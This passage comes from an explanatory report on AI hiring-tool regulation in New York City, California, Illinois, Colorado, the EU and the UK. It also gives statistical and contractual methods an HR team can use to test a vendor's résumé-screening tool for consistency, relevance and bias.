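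Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. The city interprets this to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't meet this test without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

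Enforcement has been weak. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, which also mentions a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the state comptroller. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about.

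### California, Illinois and Colorado

Under California discrimination rules in force since October 2025, employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that never tested may therefore have a weaker defense.

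From January 1, 2027, the state's privacy rules require larger businesses to tell applicants before using software to replace or substantially replace human hiring decisions. These businesses must also explain, on request, how the software reached its result. Some must let applicants opt out, with exceptions for certain hiring tools.

Under these rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a score of 67 without knowing what it measures wouldn't meet this standard, even if she has the final say.

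California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would stop employers from relying only on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. It doesn't cover screening, so it wouldn't require an employer to explain an applicant's match score. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor had until September 30, 2026 to sign or veto it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), dated October 1, still described it as awaiting a signature, so neither source settles whether it became law.

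Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. The same law bans them from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An older Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyze video interviews to tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and to get their consent before the interview. The video interview law is one of the few US laws that directly require employers to understand a tool well enough to describe it to applicants.

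Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further by requiring employers to manage the risk of discrimination and assess the impact of their tools, but the state repealed it before these duties took effect. Epstein Becker Green says the replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has narrower notice and disclosure duties.

Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defense against discrimination claims. This means they can't avoid liability by saying that the software made the decision.

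### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact to challenge hiring practices. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to stop relying on it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had already supported Mobley in court, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted. According to Mills, a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal job discrimination law.

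The order may change AI hiring less in practice than it appears to. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the EEOC had never filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the order. Applicants can still sue because a president's order can't repeal a law passed by Congress, and *Mobley* has continued since the order. But private plaintiffs need money, lawyers and data, and an applicant who sees only a rejection email has little evidence to show a lawyer.

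### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, the employer using the tool. The vendor must test and document the tool and supply instructions, which is why talentsconnect published its scoring formula. The employer must follow those instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants it is using the tool, and inform workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace.

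The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The tool's design must let them understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The Act also mentions automation bias. Someone who is rejected because of the tool, and significantly affected by the decision, can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision.

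These hiring duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027. The delay has legal force only once the EU formally adopts and publishes it, so employers should check the Act's current text before relying on the later date.

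Since February 2025, the Act's AI literacy rule has required vendors and employers to make sure, as far as they can, that staff who use AI systems know enough about them. It doesn't prescribe a course or a test. The Commission's proposal would have replaced the rule with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy, so employers should check this part of the current text too. A separate rule sets a more specific training requirement for people who oversee high-risk tools.

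### Data-protection law in the EU and UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires employers in the EU to explain automated decisions. An employer generally can't reject an applicant through a fully automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the applicant can ask for human review, give her side and challenge the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

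Two rulings by the EU's highest court make these rights more important for screening tools. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A vendor's match score could therefore count as the decision even if a recruiter clicks the reject button.

In a 2025 case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the court said that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, and a company can't refuse just because it calls its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. The court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. Kalff and Simbeck tested this kind of what-if statement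 on HR managers and found that it didn't improve their understanding, so an employer could give a legally useful explanation that its own staff misread.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make automated decisions in more situations than before, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. Employers must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get human review and challenge the outcome. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the UK regulator has applied this to cases where managers barely look at low scores before rejecting applicants.

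### What an employer risks if nobody can explain a score

An employer in the US rarely breaks the law just by being unable to explain a score, but it may then be unable to defend itself against a discrimination claim. If applicants show that a tool has a disparate impact by race or sex, the employer must prove that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. In an age case, it must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An HR manager who doesn't know whether the score measures skills, similar wording or resemblance to past hires can't supply that evidence and would have to depend on the vendor for it.

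The company usually pays the fines and damages, not the HR manager personally.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Risk if nobody can explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | In force, but enforced mainly through private lawsuits | The employer can't show that the tool is job-related |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Unclear whether it covers match scores | If it does, damages of $100 to $1,000 per willful violation for missing notices or reports |
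| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Up to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit or notice, but no penalty for a poor explanation of a score |
| California discrimination rules | In force | A weaker defense if the employer has no tests or records |
| California privacy rules | Duties for hiring tools start January 1, 2027 | A review may not count as human involvement, which triggers duties to give notice and explain |
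| Illinois | In force | The employer can't give the explanation required before an AI-analyzed video interview |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | The employer may be unable to make the required disclosures |
| EU AI Act | Delay of hiring duties to December 2027 agreed in May 2026 | Once the duties apply, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
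| EU GDPR | In force | Orders to stop using the data, compensation claims, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK data-protection law | In force | Similar orders and claims, and fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

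## How can an HR team test a tool it did not build?

An HR team can test a screening tool without seeing its code, because it controls the inputs and can record the outputs. The team should first define what the score should mean and question the vendor. Three of the five tests below use made-up applications, so an employer can run them before buying the tool. The other two need real applicants and have to wait for a pilot.

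### Write down what the score should mean

For the analyst job, the team might write: "Applicants should score higher for SQL, three years' experience, Tableau and an economics degree, in that order of importance. Their name, file format or a year out of work shouldn't matter." The team can then tell which changes to a résumé should move the score and which shouldn't.

The team should also decide in advance which results would make it stop using the tool, because explaining away a bad result is tempting once the company has paid for the software.

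### Questions for the vendor

The fullest checklist seems to be *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*, which the CHRO Association, a US group of chief HR officers, produced with workplace psychologists. It lists 13 questions, with warning signs and minimum requirements for each. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance from the UK's technology department (DSIT), has similar questions. The table combines their advice with problems described earlier.

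| Ask about | A useful answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A list of the fields that affect the score, any outside data, and what happens when the software can't read a file | "We look at the whole candidate" |
| Weights | The criteria and their weights, or a plain statement that a language model scores without fixed weights | "That's proprietary," with no offer of a test account |
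| Training data | Whose applications, from which jobs, countries and years, and what outcome the model predicts | "Millions of data points" |
| Model version | A version number, a dated list of changes, and notice of the next one | "We're always improving" |
| Validation study | A technical report with the sample size, the outcome measured and all the results, including weak ones | Testimonials, or only the best study |
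| Results by group | Numbers of applicants and selection rates for this job at this cut-off | "We pass the 80% rule," based on all customers combined |

"We don't know" can be a useful answer if the vendor then helps the employer find out.

The employer should also ask how the vendor knew which group each applicant belonged to. The *AI in Recruitment Outcomes Report*, on 2024 audits by the ICO, the UK regulator, describes several vendors that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity, often from their names. These vendors generally couldn't show that the guesses were accurate enough to reveal bias.

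The accuracy an employer needs depends on how it will use the score. One vendor told the ICO that it had no formal accuracy test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The regulator noted that this tool gave only indicative grades in a few areas, and that recruiters corrected them. The regulator also said the same standard usually wouldn't be enough for a tool that makes decisions on its own.

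The CHRO Association tells employers to require a validation study in their own organization. This is good advice for large employers but impractical for most others. If scores correlate 0.20 with job performance, a study needs about 190 hires with performance ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. A smaller employer can ask for studies of similar jobs elsewhere, though these are weaker evidence about its own jobs.

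These questions rest on professional judgment. No published study seems to show that employers who ask them end up with better tools.

### Test 1: Resubmit identical applications

An HR team can choose 20 résumés, at least half of them with scores near the cut-off, and submit each one ten times. Using a test account with the same model and settings as the live system keeps fictitious applicants out of live jobs, where they would distort selection rates and might influence a tool that learns from recruiters' decisions.

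An HR team that submits a single résumé ten times can miss a problem. If chance puts an applicant on the wrong side of the cut-off in 10% of runs, ten runs will include such an error only 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Testing twenty résumés this way makes the problem much harder to miss.

If the same résumé passes on some runs and fails on others, recruiters should read every application near the cut-off, and the employer should turn off automatic rejection. The team should also compare the tool's written reasons across runs, since it might give the same score twice but describe the applicant's SQL skills as strong the first time and doubtful the second.

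A common mistake is to submit all the copies to one job in one afternoon. The software might store its first answer and repeat it, which would make it look perfectly reliable. It's safer to spread the copies over several days and, as Privacy International did, over several identical advertisements. That group's trial is the best evidence that this test works.

### Test 2: Add or remove one real qualification

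An HR team can test a tool with about 50 pairs of résumés in which one version has a qualification the other lacks. One pair per requirement may be enough for a tool that adds up points in a fixed way. If the scores vary between runs, the team can score each version several times and compare the averages.

A score that stays the same or rises when a required qualification is removed is cause for concern. If the stronger version scores higher in 45 of 50 pairs, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%, so the tool could still get about one in five pairs wrong. The size of the change also matters. If removing Tableau lowers the analyst applicant's score by three points and saving her résumé as a PDF lowers it by eight, the file format affects her score more than the skill does.

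The pairs should include equivalent qualifications, because a tool may accept only the exact words it was given. Privacy International set a knockout question about programming languages, with "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. Its test candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL. The software gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match", partly because Java and C# were missing. The vendor replied that such questions are for strict requirements, such as a license, but the setup page in the free trial hadn't explained this.

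The usual mistake is leaving the removed skill somewhere else in the résumé. Deleting Tableau from the skills list does little if a job description still mentions "Tableau dashboards". Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their computer-generated résumé pairs and found four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. An HR team with 50 pairs can read them all. The research supporting this method is good, but it covers language models rather than finished products.

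### Test 3: Change only a name or another irrelevant sign

This test needs a larger sample of pairs than most teams expect, especially if the tool gives only a yes or no. One model tested by Gao and colleagues gave different answers to two equal candidates in 7.4% of pairs. At that rate, an employer would need about 1,450 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points in the rate of yes answers, or about 230 pairs for a gap of five points.

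Comparing scores takes fewer pairs. If a score out of 10 has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, and nothing else makes the pairs differ, 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. Using many names for each group keeps the result from depending on one unusual name.

The results are cause for concern if one group's average score is lower by more than chance would explain, or if its members fall below the cut-off more often. A large score difference in a single pair isn't enough, because the score might have changed anyway.

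The usual mistake is to let the two versions of a résumé differ in something relevant to the job. This happens easily when a language model writes them, since it may also make the older applicant's experience sound less impressive. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by measuring how much each added sign of the applicant's demographic group changes the résumé's match score. That check is circular, because a biased tool would change the score even if the qualifications were identical. It's safer to cover up the names and other signs and have someone compare the qualifications.

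Two of their other suggestions are more useful. One is to include unqualified applicants. The other is to write the résumés with one company's model and score them with another's, in case a model favors its own style.

Paired tests have the longest research record of the five, going back to studies of human employers. They can show that a name affects the score, but not how real applicants from each group will score, since real applicants also differ in schools, jobs and wording.

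### Test 4: Calculate selection rates for each job

For each job, an HR team can count how many people from each group applied and how many the tool advanced. It can then calculate the impact ratio and test whether chance could explain the gap between groups. DCI Consulting says the two most common tests are the z-test, used earlier for the pymetrics data, and Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test is safer when the numbers are small.

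Thirty applicants per group are rarely enough to settle the question. Suppose a tool advances 60% of one group and 48% of another, an impact ratio of 0.80. With 30 people in each group, the z-test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. If 18 of the first 30 advanced, the gap would be statistically significant only if 10 or fewer of the other 30 advanced, a ratio of 0.56 or lower.

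Small samples also cause false alarms. With 30 people in each group, a tool that truly advances 60% of both will still produce a ratio below 0.8 about 28% of the time. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, found that significance tests are of limited value with small samples because they miss so many real differences. Simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* showed that the 80% rule often flagged groups that didn't differ, and that adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

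The table shows how many applicants each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the z-test.

| Selection rate of the more successful group | Needed per group if the true ratio is 0.8 | Needed per group if the true ratio is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 270 | 70 |
| 30% | 860 | 200 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 720 |

The result is cause for concern if the ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation. A low ratio in a small sample is a reason to collect more data and look at the paired tests before judging whether the tool is biased or fair.

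The usual mistake is to combine data from different jobs to get a bigger sample, which can hide a problem in one job, as the pymetrics data showed. It's better to combine several rounds of hiring for the same job, as long as the tool's version and the cut-off haven't changed. Another mistake is to treat a result that isn't statistically significant as proof of fairness.

### Test 5: Read a random sample of rejected applications

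The first four tests don't show how many good applicants the tool turned away. To estimate this, people have to read rejected applications without knowing the scores.

An HR team can check a sample of the tool's rejections. Suppose the tool rejected 20,000 people over a year. The team picks 300 of them at random and removes the scores, labels and written reasons from their files. It then mixes in about 100 applications that the tool advanced, so readers can't assume that every file is a rejection. Two people read each file separately and decide whether it meets the written standard for the job, and a third settles disagreements. At two minutes per file, the first two readers would need about 13 hours each.

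Suppose they find nobody among the 300 who should have advanced. The true rate may still not be zero, because the sample could have missed the few good applicants. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 300 files is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. If more than 1% of the rejections were wrong, the team would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

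highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of files read = 3 / 300 = 1%

One percent of 20,000 is 200, so even if the team finds no mistakes in the files it reads, up to 200 people could have been wrongly rejected. To lower that limit to 20, the team would have to read 3,000 files.

If the readers instead find three good applicants, the best estimate is 1%, or 200 people, but the plausible range is about 40 to 580.

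The calculation also assumes that readers recognize every good application they read. If they recognize only 60% and find none in 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or 330 people.

The team should compare the files the tool rejected with those it advanced. If human reviewers would advance 30% of the rejected candidates and 35% of the advanced ones, the tool is barely separating stronger candidates from weaker ones. Some qualified candidates may be rejected without any error because there are more of them than interview slots. Their rejection is a concern if they look as good as the candidates who advanced, or if the tool misread their résumés.

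Reviewers often make the mistake of reading the applications just below the cut-off instead of a random sample. Those applications are worth reading, but reviewers who read only those will miss a strong applicant whom a parsing error placed at the bottom. The ICO suggests that vendors do both random reviews and reviews triggered by warning signs, such as an unclear input.

An overall sample can also miss a problem in one job. If the 20,000 rejections came equally from 20 jobs, the sample would include about 15 files from each. Finding no errors in 15 files is consistent with a true error rate as high as 18%, so an important job needs its own sample.

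The mathematics of sampling is well established, but no employer seems to have published results from using this test on a screening tool. The regulator clearly wants employers to do a check of this kind. A case study in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer that had no evidence that it periodically reviewed its tool's decisions or tracked how often people with red scores got job offers. The ICO concluded that the employer was probably treating applicants' information unfairly.

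### Get legal advice before collecting group data

To calculate selection rates by race, sex or disability, an HR team needs sensitive information about candidates, and the rules for handling it differ by country. Under UK law, even an ethnicity guessed from a name is sensitive data if the company guesses it on purpose. The ICO recommends an optional survey after the recruitment process instead of guessing. Most of the tools in its 2026 review included an optional question like this at the end, and employers didn't use the answers to choose candidates. People who answer may differ from those who don't, so the team should report how many didn't answer.

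A lawyer should advise on who may see the data, how long to keep it, and what the employer must do if it finds a gap. In the US, the employer should also ask the lawyer whether the results would stay confidential in a lawsuit, as the data from Workday's bias tests did.

The CHRO Association warns that adding points for one group to close a gap is unlawful, and advises employers to be suspicious of vendors that promise to do it. A safer response is to look for the requirement or input that causes the gap and check whether the job needs it.

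### Put the right to test in the contract

An employer has the most bargaining power before it signs. James and Capper (2026), in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, advise employers to review their agreements with suppliers and recruitment agencies. The tests above would require terms such as these:

- The employer may submit fictitious applications, in a test account that matches the live system, and may share the results with its lawyers, auditors and regulators.
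- The vendor records the model version, settings and original score for every application, and lets the employer export them.
- The vendor gives notice before changing the model or scoring method, and keeps the old version available until open jobs close.
- The vendor supplies its validation reports and its results by group, and updates them after major changes.
- The employer can turn off automatic rejection at any time, and can end the contract if the tool fails agreed tests.
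- The contract says who owns the applicants' data, whether the vendor may train on it, and what happens to it afterward.

A small employer may not get all of this. The test account and notice of changes are probably the most important, because without them the employer can't repeat its tests or know when to do so.

### Retest after every update

A test result applies only to the version that the employer tested. DSIT's guidance gives a hypothetical example of an employer that asks for a bias audit every six months and after major updates. When one audit finds a problem, the vendor returns to the earlier version while it investigates. The audit schedule is reasonable, and some employers told the ICO that they review bias monthly.

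The test that takes the least work is to keep 50 test applications and their scores, then run the applications again every month and after each announced change. Six months is too long to wait between runs, since one vendor in Privacy International's trial releases a new version about once a month. If most of the scores suddenly move, the vendor has probably changed something, even if it didn't say so. The HR team should then repeat the qualification and name tests before relying on the new scores. It shouldn't give the vendor its test applications, because the vendor could adjust the software to do well on them.

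Selection rates and random readings take longer to collect. They make sense once or twice a year for jobs with many applicants, and after any change to the cut-off or requirements.

### When to stop using a tool

An employer can stop relying on the tool without canceling the contract by first turning off automatic rejection and hiding the scores while recruiters read applications in random order. It should do so right away if identical applications often get different outcomes, if removing a required qualification doesn't lower scores, or if readers find strong applicants among the rejected at a rate above the limit the team set in advance.

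If a tool shows adverse impact that chance doesn't explain, the employer needs legal advice and evidence that the score predicts performance in that job. If neither the vendor nor the employer has such evidence, continuing to use the score is hard to defend. An employer should also stop using the tool if the vendor won't allow tests or say which version is running, because the employer then can't find out whether the tool works.

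In another of DSIT's invented examples, an audit shows that a résumé-scoring tool may put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The employer keeps the tool but has people review applications from anyone who declares a disability. This protects only applicants who are willing to declare one, so the employer has to tell applicants about the tool and the alternative before they apply.

Fixing the software doesn't help applicants the fault has already affected. The employer should find the people it rejected while the fault was present and have someone read their applications, starting with jobs that are still open.
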